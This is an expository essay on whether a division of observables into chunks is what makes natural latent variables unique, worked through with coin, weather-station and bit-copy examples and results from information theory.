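# Whether a given factorization of observables supplies the structure that makes latent variables identifiable

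## The question and the ideas it needs

A latent variable is a quantity that a statistical model includes to explain recorded data but that isn't recorded directly. For example, a psychologist may posit a general ability to explain why people's scores on different tests rise and fall together, and a gambler may posit a bias to explain how a coin lands. Latent variables are identifiable when the distribution of the data and the stated assumptions together determine them, up to some stated ambiguity.

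Two bodies of theory give conditions under which latent variables are identifiable. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that a certain kind of latent variable, the natural latent, is unique once someone has divided the data into parts. Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover causally related latent variables from raw data such as pixels. Researchers there have proved that raw data alone do not determine the latent variables, and they restore uniqueness by adding information such as a time stamp or a second simultaneous measurement. The division into parts may be an addition of the same kind, or it may be something weaker that any observer has without extra information.

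### One coin, two explanations

Suppose Alice and Bob watch the same coin. Alice's model contains a fixed bias p between 0 and 1, and each flip lands heads with probability p. She does not know p and holds every value equally likely. Bob imagines an urn that starts with one white and one black ball, and his model contains no bias. Each flip is a draw from the urn, white for heads, after which the ball goes back together with another of the same colour. The urn's contents are in effect a tally of past flips, so after n flips with h heads, the chance of heads on the next is (h + 1)/(n + 2).

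For the sequence heads, heads, tails, Bob multiplies 1/2 by 2/3 by 1/4 and gets 1/12. Alice averages p²(1 − p) over all values of p from 0 to 1 and also gets 1/12. Both models give any particular sequence of n flips with h heads the probability h!(n − h)!/(n + 1)!, so no one could tell them apart by betting on the flips. Yet Alice believes the flips depend on a fixed number, while Bob believes they depend on a record that grows with every flip.

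Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, review both ways of building a model. One can posit a parameter with a prior distribution, as Alice does, or specify directly how past observations bear on the next one, as Bob does. De Finetti's theorem connects the two. If an observer treats the flips as exchangeable, meaning that their order is uninformative, and the sequence could go on forever, then the flips behave as though a hidden parameter governed them all. Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, apply this to language models, which predict the next item from earlier ones and have no explicit parameter. They call the parameter "fictitious" because it is never observed, and prefer to speak only of data not yet seen.

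In the coin example, the proportion of white balls in Bob's urn settles towards a limit as the flips accumulate, and that limit plays the same role as Alice's p. Given an endless record of flips, Bob could therefore translate her concept into his own terms. Such a translation is not guaranteed in general. Wentworth and Lorell trace this worry to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who pointed out that models can make all the same testable predictions and still differ completely in their internal structure. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an online essay on the same theory, gives a harder example in which Alice explains a string of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same string using a large neural network with messy internals.

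### The vocabulary

An observable is a quantity whose values the agent or learner records or predicts, such as the result of a coin's tenth flip. A latent variable is an unrecorded quantity included in a model to explain the observables. When the coin's bias is unknown, as in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025), the latent variable is the probability of heads.

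The joint distribution of several variables gives the probability of every combination of their values. For the first two flips, Alice and Bob both assign 1/3 to two heads, 1/3 to two tails and 1/6 to each mixed result. These flips are not independent, because a head on the first flip raises the probability of a head on the second from 1/2 to 2/3. But they are conditionally independent given the bias p, so someone who knows that p is 0.7 learns nothing about the second flip from the first. In symbols, P(X1, X2 | p) = P(X1 | p) × P(X2 | p).

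Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is the average, over the possible outcomes, of minus the base-2 logarithm of the outcome's probability. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has zero. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. It is zero exactly when X determines Y, as a reading in Celsius determines the reading in Fahrenheit. Wentworth and Lorell treat Y as *nearly* a function of X when H(Y|X) is small.

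The two temperature scales also show what "up to" means in identifiability. If data determine how hot something is but not which scale to use, they identify temperature up to a change of scale. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. Hidden factors z produce an observation x = g(z) through an unknown map g, and a learner computes its own representation f(x). The learner has identified the factors up to a class of transformations G if the map from z to f(g(z)) is in G. The result is stronger when G is smaller.

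Their example is a resistor in a circuit. Four quantities lie behind the sensor readings: ambient temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. A learner that reports (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) has found each quantity up to a rescaling. A learner that reports four different mixtures of all the quantities may have kept all the information without separating them. Some ambiguity always remains. *TRACE* (2026), which studies latent processes that unfold over time, explains that observations alone cannot determine the order in which a learner lists the latent variables, or the scale and warping of each. Sometimes the ambiguity is larger. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes results in which the learner recovers only blocks of variables, and the variables within a block may remain mixed.

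Wentworth and Lorell count two latent variables as the same if each determines the other, which is a looser standard than most of this literature uses. The essay *natural latents the concepts*, published on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a gas near equilibrium. Temperature, pressure and density obey a law that gives any one from the other two, so the pair of temperature and pressure is the same latent variable as the pair of pressure and density. The four blended readings from the circuit would also meet this standard if the blending could be undone. "Unique" therefore has a weaker meaning in this theory than in the other, and a comparison of the two has to account for that.

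In the circuit, voltage is current times resistance, and resistance depends on temperature, so only two of the four quantities can vary freely. A description using only temperature (T) and current (I) is as valid as one that lists all four. Joshi and colleagues hold that the choice between these descriptions depends on the task and cannot be determined from the representation.

### What a learner may be handed

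Alice and Bob disagreed about nearly everything behind the data, but both assumed that the data came as a sequence of separate flips, which is already structure. It helps to distinguish three possible starting points for a learner.

The simplest probabilistic description is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. For example, four possible outcomes, a, b, c and d, might have probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45. This list contains no information about what a has in common with b. There is only one variable, with four possible values, so one cannot ask whether two variables are independent.

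A learner with more information has coordinates for the outcomes. Suppose the outcomes come from two weather stations, one on each side of a valley. Outcome a is rain on both sides, b is rain in the west only, c is rain in the east only, and d is dry weather on both sides. Each outcome is now a pair of values, one for the west and one for the east. A factorization of the observables presents the possible outcomes as a list of separate variables in this way. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, builds a theory of time and causation on such objects, which he describes as "sets expressed as Cartesian products". In such a set, every combination of coordinate values corresponds to exactly one outcome.

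When there are many coordinates, a third step is to sort them into chunks. A record of a thousand flips has a thousand coordinates, and a statistician may treat the first 500 as one chunk, X1, and the last 500 as another, X2. Ye and Namkoong face the same choice with text. They use the document as their unit because word order matters but document order, for their purposes, does not, and they restrict their conclusions to units of that size. Wentworth and Lorell begin at this third step. They assume that both agents can agree on *some* way to break the observables up into X1 and X2, and they flag this assumption as crucial. They usually picture the chunks as separate in space or time, though their mathematics does not require it.

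One can therefore change a division in two ways. Regrouping keeps the recorded coordinates and changes which chunk each belongs to. For example, the statistician could put the odd-numbered flips in one chunk and the even-numbered flips in the other. Recoding replaces the coordinates with an invertible function of all of them. In the valley, one could describe each day by the weather in the west and whether both sides have the same weather. This loses no information, because these two facts together determine the weather in the east.

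The outcomes and their probabilities are the same in both coordinate systems, but the pattern of dependence changes. In the original coordinates, rain in the west raises the chance of rain in the east from 0.5 to 0.9, and a sensible observer would look for a common cause, such as a weather front. In the new coordinates, the sides agree with probability 0.9 whether or not it rains in the west. Rain in the west and agreement between the sides are therefore independent, so there is no dependence for a common cause to explain.

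Most people will feel that west and east are the real variables and that "agreement" is an artificial one. They may well be right, but their feeling depends on knowing where the stations are, information that the four probabilities don't include.

### The charge, and what hangs on it

The objection to the natural latent theorem is that its success may depend on how the observables are divided into chunks. If data alone do not identify the latent variables, but data together with a division into chunks do, then the division may supply the structure that identifies them. Two agents would then arrive at the same concept partly because the theorem assumes they start with the same division.

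Readers of the theory raised versions of this early. In the discussion under *natural latents the concepts*, one objected to the idea that "dog" names a cluster of similar things. They argued that finding the cluster requires already knowing which properties to compare, such as fur, bark or genome, so the account only moves the choice from objects to properties. Someone replying in the same thread accepted that the choice of axes is "a separate degree of freedom which has to be handled somehow", but hoped that many choices of properties would yield the same cluster. The essay makes a similar claim about chunks, that in typical systems many ways of carving give approximately the same latent variable. It also chooses its chunks with some care. Individual dogs are poor chunks for the general properties of dogs, since any one dog might have three legs, so the essay uses random sets of a thousand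 or ten thousand dogs instead.

Rimon, another forum commenter, wrote this as a line of pseudocode in which one function gets chunks from the data and a second then looks for a natural latent over them. The theorem concerns the second function. Rimon remarked that chunking is a problem that "needs to be solved anyway".

The charge matters more because Wentworth and Lorell want the theorem to explain when agents with different internal models can translate each other's concepts, whether the agents are people from different cultures, scientists on either side of a change of theory, or humans and AI systems. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* names two uses in AI. One is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, where the valuable and difficult task is to match something inside the network to something in the world that people also have a concept of. The other is learning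 human values. People care about friends and trees, which are latent variables in their own models of the world, so a machine that is to pursue what they care about needs some counterpart of those variables. Joshi and colleagues report a related interest among interpretability researchers, who increasingly treat identifiability as a precondition for trusting their interpretations.

There is some reason to expect translation to be possible. There are 2^8,000,000 possible one-megabyte images, and *natural latents the concepts* points out that learning an arbitrary rule for sorting them into dogs and non-dogs would take roughly that many labelled examples. People usually learn the word "dog" from one to five. They must therefore do nearly all the learning before anyone supplies a label, by noticing patterns in the world that other people notice too. This seems to conflict with the finding that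 unlabelled data alone do not determine latent variables. The two are easiest to reconcile if people share something beyond the raw distribution of what they see, perhaps a common way of dividing it up.

It is harder to say whether an AI system would also share the factorization. A commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* noted that AI systems can learn from variables that humans can barely interpret. The reply was that this does no harm, because the two agents may differ about the rest of the world as long as they make the same predictions about some part of it, X. This requires only modest agreement in prediction, but the theorem also requires the two agents to divide X in the same way.

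## What the natural latent theorem proves from given chunks

### Two agents and a shared division

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, again called Alice and Bob, who agree on the probability P(X = x) of every value x of the observables and divide them into the same chunks, X1 and X2. The theorem takes this division as given.

Each agent also has a latent variable that accounts for all the dependence between X1 and X2 in that agent's own model. Alice wants a guarantee that the value of her latent variable can be worked out from the value of Bob's. Because she does not know Bob's model, the guarantee has to cover every latent variable he might be using that accounts for the dependence between X1 and X2.

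### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable M mediates between the chunks X1 and X2 if they are conditionally independent given M, that is, if P(X1, X2 | M) = P(X1 | M) × P(X2 | M). The conditional mutual information I(X1; X2 | M) measures how far this equation is from holding. It is the average number of bits by which learning one chunk reduces uncertainty about the other for someone who already knows M, and it is zero exactly when the equation holds. M mediates to within ε if I(X1; X2 | M) is at most ε. For two chunks, this equals the measure in the original paper, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another) between the true joint distribution and the one that the equation would produce.

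A latent variable R is redundant if each chunk alone determines it, so that R = f1(X1) and R = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. In the approximate version, the conditional entropies H(R|X1) and H(R|X2) are both at most ε. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, the chunks are small patches of a picture of a bicycle, and R is the bicycle's colour, which a viewer can tell from any single patch.

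A mediator must contain enough information, and a redundant variable must not contain too much. In a gas at equilibrium, pressure and temperature together mediate between two well-separated regions, and they still do if the result of an unrelated die roll is added. Whether the gas is hotter than 50°C is redundant, since it can be determined from either region alone, but it contains too little information to mediate. A natural latent satisfies both conditions, and the pair of pressure and temperature does so to a very good approximation.

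Both definitions refer to X1 and X2 separately, so neither makes sense until someone has divided X.

### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Intuitively, a mediator M carries all the information the chunks share, so any information fully present in both chunks must also be in M. In the exact case the proof takes five lines, each marked here by whether it uses the chunks.

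1. Because R is redundant, R = f1(X1) and R = f2(X2). *Uses the chunks.*
2. Because M mediates, X1 and X2 are independent once M has some particular value m. *Uses the chunks.*
3. Functions of independent quantities are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent given m. *Uses the chunks.*
4. Both functions equal R, so R is independent of itself given m. For every value r, then, P(R = r | m) = P(R = r | m) × P(R = r | m). *Uses the chunks, since the two copies of R come from different ones.*
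5. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. Given m, one value of R therefore has probability 1 and the rest have probability 0, which means that M determines R. *Does not use the chunks.*

The approximate case also has a short proof. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives one in terms of entropy, which comes down to two inequalities:

H(R|M) ≤ I(R; X1 | M) + H(R|X1)

I(R; X1 | M) ≤ I(X1; X2 | M) + H(R|X2)

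The upper inequality splits the uncertainty about R that remains given M into a part that X1 would remove and a part that would survive even then. The lower one holds because X2 nearly determines R, so if X1 carries information about R, it carries almost as much about X2. Together they give

H(R|M) ≤ I(X1; X2 | M) + H(R|X1) + H(R|X2)

The uncertainty about R given M is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. If each error is at most 0.01 bits, M determines R to within 0.03 bits. Both inequalities use the chunks, and every term on the right-hand side of the result contains at least one chunk.

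Wentworth and Lorell prove the same bound with diagrams. They draw M with an arrow to each chunk, then attach one copy of R to X1 and another to X2. Their Dangly Bit Lemma permits these attachments, which add H(R|X1) and H(R|X2) bits of error, respectively. Removing the chunks leaves M with an arrow to each copy of R, and R can be independent of itself given M only if M determines R. This short proof first appeared in July 2024, in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*.

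### The bound on two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it in two batches of 1,000, which are the chunks. For each batch, she computes the median, which is the face that came up more often.

The bias mediates exactly because the flips are independent given the bias. The candidate for R is the median of the first batch. The first batch determines it exactly, but the second determines it only approximately, because a nearly fair coin may show more heads in one batch and more tails in the other.

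Averaging the remaining uncertainty over all 1,001 × 1,001 pairs of head counts for the two batches gives an error of H(R|X2) ≈ 0.058 bits. A rough check gives about 0.06 bits. The bias can be estimated to within about ±0.03 from a thousand flips, so the median is substantially uncertain only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That range contains about 6% of the prior probability, and the uncertainty within it is roughly one bit.

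As Wentworth and Lorell state it, the theorem counts the larger redundancy error twice, so it guarantees that the bias determines Carol's median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. They leave a sharper bound as an exercise, and it follows from the inequality above. One of the two redundancy errors is zero, so the sharper bound is 0.058 bits, which is fairly close to the true value of H(R|M), about 0.041 bits.

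Neither variable in this example is a good natural latent. The median is nearly redundant but does not mediate. Even if Carol knows that most flips were heads, her first batch still helps her predict whether the second will contain 600 heads or 900. The bias mediates perfectly, but it is a real number, so no finite number of flips can determine it exactly. That is why *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* takes the bias of a die only "to reasonable precision". Rounding makes the bias easier to recover from one batch but leaves some dependence between the batches unexplained.

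### From the theorem to translation between agents

Suppose N is a natural latent over the chunks X1 and X2. N is redundant, so every mediator determines it and therefore contains at least the information in N. Wentworth and Lorell call this minimality. N is also a mediator, so it determines every redundant variable, and in that sense it is the largest of them. If N and N′ are both natural latents over the same chunks, each determines the other. In the approximate case, each has only a few bits or a fraction of a bit of entropy given the other, depending on the errors. This uniqueness result holds relative to X1 and X2 and does not cover other divisions of the same data.

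The theorem concerns variables in a single joint distribution, but Alice's and Bob's latent variables belong to different models. If Alice's latent variable is redundant, it is a function of the observables, so Bob can compute it in his own model. He gives every outcome the same probability as she does, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) match in his model whenever they match in hers. The theorem therefore applies in Bob's model, and since his own latent variable mediates, it determines hers.

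This half of the argument uses only Alice's redundancy and Bob's mediation. The requirement that Alice's latent variable also mediate excludes trivial choices such as a constant, which everyone can compute but which explains nothing.

The translatability theorem also has a converse. If Alice's latent variable mediates, and every latent variable open to Bob determines it, then hers must be a natural latent. The proof uses the fact that Bob may choose X1 itself as his latent variable. This choice is allowed because once X1 is known, X2 gives no further information about it, so the chunks are independent given X1. X1 must therefore determine Alice's latent variable. Bob could also choose X2, so X2 must determine it too. Together these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

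In the converse, the chunks define which latent variables Bob may use, and they also provide the two test cases that force Alice's latent variable to be redundant. In each test case, Bob uses the raw contents of one chunk as his latent variable, which few real agents would do. If Alice knew that Bob's latent variable was simple, or that he had learned it in some particular way, a weaker condition might be enough. Wentworth and Lorell accordingly claim that their conditions are the most general ones only "absent further constraints".

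### What happens with a single chunk

If X is one undivided variable, every latent variable mediates, including a constant, because there is no second chunk for the first to be independent of. Redundancy requires only that X determine the latent variable, which is true of every function of X. Every function of X therefore counts as a natural latent.

Without the division into west and east, for example, each day in the valley with two weather stations has one of four outcomes with no parts, a, b, c or d. These outcomes can be sorted into groups in fifteen ways, from a single group of four to four groups of one, and each sorting gives a different function of the outcome. All fifteen functions would be natural latents. They are not equivalent, since the constant function gives no information about the day's outcome and the finest sorting determines it exactly.

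Uniqueness and the central theorem therefore both fail for a single chunk. The constant mediates and X is redundant, but the constant does not determine X. The proof fails at its fourth line, which requires two copies of R from independent places. The theorem must assume that the observables are divided into at least two chunks.

### The demanding condition

Every pair of chunks has mediators, which are variables that make the chunks independent when conditioned on. As Bob's choice shows, X1 is itself a mediator whatever the distribution, and so is X2. The theorem therefore applies even where nature has not supplied a special mediating variable, such as a weather front over the valley.

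The theorem does require the latent variable Bob uses to be a mediator. Suppose that in his model a front explains part of the dependence between the stations, and a direct influence of western weather on eastern weather explains the rest. The theorem then doesn't apply to his front, which need not determine Alice's latent variable.

A mediator that is also redundant is hard to find. In the valley, the western weather is an exact mediator, but the stations agree on only 90% of days, so the eastern weather alone leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. A constant is redundant because it can be computed from either station's weather, but it leaves all 0.53 bits of mutual information between the stations unexplained.

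### When an exact natural latent exists

If N is an exact natural latent, redundancy means that f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1. Wentworth and Lorell call this a deterministic constraint between the chunks, since some combinations of X1 and X2 can never occur. Mediation then means that the chunks are independent given the value of the constraint. The converse follows directly, so an exact natural latent exists if and only if the chunks are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them.

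The valley would satisfy this if each station printed the season next to its reading, the year had a wet season and a dry one, and rain in the west were independent of rain in the east within each season. The season would then be an exact natural latent, because either printout would reveal it and it would account for all the dependence between them.

Information theorists had studied the same structure for decades. In 1973 Peter Gács and János Körner asked how much randomness two people can extract in common if each sees only one of two correlated variables. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) describes the answer using a graph that has a dot for each value of X1 and a dot for each value of X2, with a line joining any two values that can occur together. Any variable that both people can compute must have the same value at both ends of every line,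 and therefore throughout every connected piece. The label of the connected piece is itself such a variable, and its entropy is the Gács–Körner common information.

This label always exists. *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015) states that it is unique up to relabelling and that every other variable computable from each chunk alone is a function of it. In general, the label does not mediate between the chunks. The common information is at most the mutual information I(X1; X2), and the two are equal exactly when the chunks are independent given the label, so an exact natural latent exists if and only if they are equal. Ten years before Wentworth and Lorell's paper, *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) gave the same two conditions, saying that a common core Q "perfectly resolves" the pair when I(X1;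 X2 | Q) = 0 and H(Q|X1) = H(Q|X2) = 0.

In the exact case, uniqueness is an old result about a pair of variables. The newer work extends it to approximate latents and applies it to agents with different models. The older theory depends on the division into chunks just as much, since the two sets of dots in the graph are the values of the two chunks.

The original valley fails the test because all four combinations of weather occur, so the graph is a single connected piece, the label is constant, and the common information is zero. More data of the same kind would not help. Gács and Körner let the two people use long runs of independent repetitions and required only that their probability of disagreeing approach zero. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (2023) proves that even then, the extractable information equals the mutual information only in the special case just described.

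*Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, another LessWrong essay, illustrates how fragile exact agreement is. Alice sees a fair bit. Bob sees the same bit, except that with some probability an independent fair bit replaces it. In the valley case, this probability is 20%.

| Chance of replacement | Common information (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.955 |
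| 10% | 0 | 0.714 |
| 20% (the valley) | 0 | 0.531 |

Adding 1% noise barely changes the statistical dependence, but it leaves nothing that Alice and Bob can both extract with certainty. Carol's coin has the same problem, since any head count in one batch can occur with any head count in the other. Real measurements nearly always contain some noise, so the theory is useful only to the extent that its approximate version works.

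The same essay uses Aaron Wyner's measure of the least information about the chunks that any exact mediator must contain. For the valley, the mediator with the least information resembles a weather front that is present on half of all days. Each station independently departs from the front's weather on about 5.3% of days, and this model reproduces the four probabilities exactly. The front carries 0.873 bits of information about the two stations, which share only 0.531 bits with each other. Any exact mediator must therefore carry more information than the stations share, and one station alone cannot supply the surplus.

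### Latent variables that contain noise

Wentworth and Lorell earlier used a weaker redundancy condition, which required each chunk to add almost no information about the latent variable L once the other was known. In other words, I(L; X2 | X1) and I(L; X1 | X2) both had to be small, but L itself could remain uncertain. They call a latent variable that mediates and meets this weaker condition a stochastic natural latent, and one that mediates and meets the full condition a deterministic natural latent.

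A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave the example of a bathroom mirror and a person's skin, where the temperature affects whether the mirror fogs and whether the person has goose pimples. If both respond at about the same temperature, either one gives nearly all the information about the temperature that the two give together. But neither gives the temperature in degrees, so the temperature is a stochastic latent. Its deterministic counterpart is roughly whether the room is above or below the temperature at which the mirror and skin respond.

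The weaker, stochastic condition does not guarantee uniqueness. Appending an independent random number to a stochastic natural latent gives another stochastic natural latent. If two agents each append a different number, neither agent's latent variable determines the other's.

It is also surprisingly hard to make the errors small, even in the weaker sense. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives an identity that holds for any latent variable and any pair of chunks:

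I(L; X1 | X2) + I(L; X2 | X1) = I(L; X1, X2) + I(X1; X2 | L) − I(X1; X2)

For Carol's coin, with L as the exact bias, the two batches together carry about 4.9 bits of information about the bias and share about 3.9 bits. The mediation error is zero, so the two redundancy errors add up to about one bit, or half a bit each. Longer batches would not reduce these errors, because a second batch always doubles the sample, which halves the variance of the estimate and adds about half a bit of information. The errors do shrink as a proportion of the information the batches share, which grows without limit as the batches lengthen. The essay also considers two jointly Gaussian (bell-shaped) measurements that agree almost perfectly. Even there, the latent variable that best balances the errors has about a fifth of a bit of each.

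### The withdrawn proof and its replacement

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable errors. The exact case is easy because the label of the connected piece is deterministic. They offered a bounty for the approximate case in April 2025 and published a proof on 22 August 2025 in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. One step replaced the latent variable with a fresh random draw based on one chunk alone, and relied on a lemma that this would increase the redundancy errors only modestly.

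Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed in October 2025 that the lemma was wrong. Lorell reported this at the end of that month in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. There he proved the step for a different measure of error, but could not restore the original proof, which he and Wentworth withdrew. The theorems of September 2025 still hold because they assume deterministic redundancy from the start, but it is no longer certain that this assumption loses little generality.

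The conjecture now has a proof. On 11 August 2026 Lorell, in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, announced one that he had developed with the help of language models and checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs line by line. It covers any two chunks with finitely many values and any latent variable L over them. There is always a function D of the observables such that

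I(X1; X2 | D) + H(D|X1) + H(D|X2) ≤ C × [I(X1; X2 | L) + I(L; X1 | X2) + I(L; X2 | X1)]

Here C is the same constant for all distributions, and the proof gives C = 1771. A reader who had independently written a formal statement of the conjecture before the announcement used Lorell's files to prove that version too. Others have since lowered the constant to 698 and then to 96, and have shown that it cannot be below about 1.948. Another Lean proof covers any number of chunks, with a bound that depends on how many there are. All these results take the chunks as input.

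The bound concerns the sum of the errors, and a natural strengthening of it is false. One reader hoped to find a deterministic latent that explains at least as much of the dependence as L does, with redundancy errors at most a fixed multiple of L's, but another posted a counterexample found by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5. In the valley example, suppose L gives the western weather on one random day in a hundred and is blank otherwise. It explains about 0.005 of the 0.531 bits of dependence and has a total redundancy error of about 0.005 bits. A constant explains slightly less than L, so it does not qualify. Every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, a hundred times that of L, and the ratio grows without limit as the non-blank days become rarer.

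The size of C also matters in practice. With the exact bias as L, the errors for Carol's coin add up to about one bit, so C = 96 guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most about 96 bits. A constant function leaves all the dependence unexplained and still has an error of only 3.9 bits, so the guarantee is useless for 2,000 coin flips. If C could be reduced to 2, the bound would be about two bits, roughly half the information the two batches share.

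## How the latent changes when the same data are divided differently

For each division of the data into chunks, the theorem allows at most one natural latent, up to relabelling. A small example lets us list every division and see how the latent changes. Suppose three independent fair coin flips give the bits a, b and c. An observer, Dana, writes down a, b, a and c in that order, so if a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, she writes 1011. The eight possible outcomes are equally likely, and each produces a different string.

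### Seven ways to group four coordinates

There are seven ways to divide four coordinates into two chunks. Four of these separate one coordinate from the other three, and three split the coordinates into pairs. The table lists the natural latent for each division of Dana's record, (a, b, a, c), and of a second record, (a, b, a, b).

| Positions in the two chunks | Latent for (a, b, a, c) | Latent for (a, b, a, b) |
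|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, 3, 4 | a | a |
| 2 and 1, 3, 4 | constant | b |
| 3 and 1, 2, 4 | a | a |
| 4 and 1, 2, 3 | constant | b |
| 1, 2 and 3, 4 | a | a and b |
| 1, 3 and 2, 4 | constant | constant |
| 1, 4 and 2, 3 | a | a and b |

When Dana groups positions 1 and 2 against positions 3 and 4, her chunks are (a, b) and (a, c). Each chunk determines a, and the chunks are independent given a because b and c are, so a is an exact natural latent. When she groups positions 1 and 3 together, both copies of a fall in the same chunk. The chunks then have nothing in common, so only a constant satisfies both conditions.

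In any record made of copies of independent bits, the natural latent consists of the bits that have a copy in each chunk. Regrouping Dana's record can therefore remove a from the latent, but it can't make b or c the latent, because she wrote each of those only once. Regrouping (a, b, a, b) can make the latent a, b, both or nothing. If someone writes each of ten bits twice, each of the 1,024 subsets of those bits is the natural latent for some grouping. Every subset comes from 512 groupings, except the empty one, which comes from 511, so no subset is much more common than the others.

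In physical systems, too, the latent depends on how the data are divided. Wentworth and Lorell describe two gas-filled pistons that push against each other until their pressures match, although their temperatures differ. The natural latent is a piston's pressure and temperature when the chunks are separate regions inside that piston, but only the shared pressure when one chunk comes from each piston.

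Extra copies make the grouping matter less. Suppose Dana writes *a* twenty times, and *b* and *c* once each. There are 2,097,151 ways to divide these 22 coordinates into two chunks, and all of them give *a* except the three that keep every copy of *a* together. With only two copies, three of the seven groupings were exceptions.

### Recoding the same eight outcomes

Suppose Eli watches the same three coins and writes (b, a, b, c). Anyone who has Dana's record can work out Eli's, and vice versa, so both observers have the same information. But the four groupings that gave a for Dana give b for Eli.

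The two records are statistically identical. In both, the first and third digits always agree, and the eight strings with that property are equally likely. The theorem gives the same result for both, the digit in positions 1 and 3, but that digit is a fact about a different coin for Dana than for Eli.

Observers could also repeat something other than a single coin. There are 35 ways to split the eight outcomes into two groups of four. For any of these splits, an observer can record the group in both positions 1 and 3, and use positions 2 and 4 to distinguish the four outcomes within it. If the groups are divided by whether most of the coins landed heads, the majority is the natural latent for that observer.

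The point extends to any finite set of outcomes and any function f of them. Suppose one chunk contains the complete outcome and the other contains only f. Both chunks determine f, and f leaves no uncertainty in the smaller chunk, so f is an exact natural latent. Eight outcomes can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and each grouping is the natural latent of some record. All 4,140 would qualify if the record were a single undivided chunk. With two chunks of this kind, only one qualifies, and which one depends on the choice of record.

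An observer can replace the contents of one chunk with any invertible function of that chunk without changing the latent, because mediation and redundancy both treat a chunk as a whole. In the grouping (a, b) against (a, c), Dana could replace (a, b) with b and a digit recording whether a and b differ, and a would still be the natural latent. A recoding can change the latent only if it mixes the contents of different chunks.

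In these records, the coordinates determine which facts about the outcome are repeated, and the grouping determines which repeated facts appear on both sides of the boundary. The coordinates also create the impossible combinations that exact natural latents depend on. In Dana's record, these are the eight strings whose first and third digits differ. They exist only because she chose to write each outcome as four digits, and a plain list of the eight equally likely outcomes would not contain them.

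### What a distribution contains without coordinates

Without coordinates, a finite distribution is only a list of probabilities, so a method that uses nothing else must give the same answer after any renaming of the outcomes that preserves those probabilities. For eight equally likely outcomes, there are 40,320 such renamings. Of the 4,140 ways to group the outcomes, only two stay the same under every renaming, the one that puts all the outcomes in a single group and the one that puts each outcome in its own group. The method could therefore return a constant or the complete outcome, but never a, b or c.

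A method that uses only the probabilities can pick out slightly more sortings when the probabilities are unequal. In the valley with two weather stations, the four outcomes have probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, and the method can pick out five of the fifteen sortings. One of the five separates the likely outcomes, where the stations agree, from the unlikely ones, where they disagree. None of the five sorts the outcomes by the western weather alone or the eastern weather alone. If all the probabilities were different, the method could tell every outcome apart, but only by its probability. It would have to treat a weather record and a medical record the same way if their lists of probabilities matched.

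Continuous data provide even less structure. A distribution is atomless if every single outcome has probability zero, as with a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. John von Neumann began the general study of such distributions in 1932, and Vladimir Rokhlin developed the theory in 1940. They studied standard probability spaces, which include practically every distribution in applied work, even those over infinite sequences and random paths. Two spaces are isomorphic if an invertible map between them preserves all probabilities, ignoring sets of probability zero. Every atomless standard space is isomorphic to the interval from 0 to 1 with the uniform distribution, so all such spaces are isomorphic to one another.

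For example, the binary digits of a uniformly random number between 0 and 1 are independent fair bits. If the odd-numbered digits form one new number and the even-numbered digits form another, the two new numbers are independent and uniform, and interleaving their digits recovers the original. One coordinate has become two, so the distribution does not determine even the number of coordinates. By the same theorem, a distribution over photographs and a distribution over sound recordings are the same object if both are atomless and standard, so no method could find temperatures or dogs in the photographs from that object alone.

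A theory that allows only smooth or simple recodings adds something to the distribution, because a map is smooth or simple only relative to some description of the outcomes. This is true even if it is reasonable to exclude the other maps, which can send nearly equal numbers to distant points.

### Choosing the properties of a dog

The dispute over what makes dogs a natural category raises the same problem. Wentworth and Lorell have a fictional researcher object that different axes, the properties used to compare things, produce very different clusters. Their answer relies on redundancy. People can recognise a dog by its face, fur, bark or genome, and clustering animals by genome would give much the same group as clustering them by appearance. They therefore propose to look for clusters that barely change when the axes do.

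One commenter objected that choosing the properties already requires the concept of a dog, but agreed that it is interesting and important that familiar properties lead to the same clusters. That result does not explain where the familiar properties come from.

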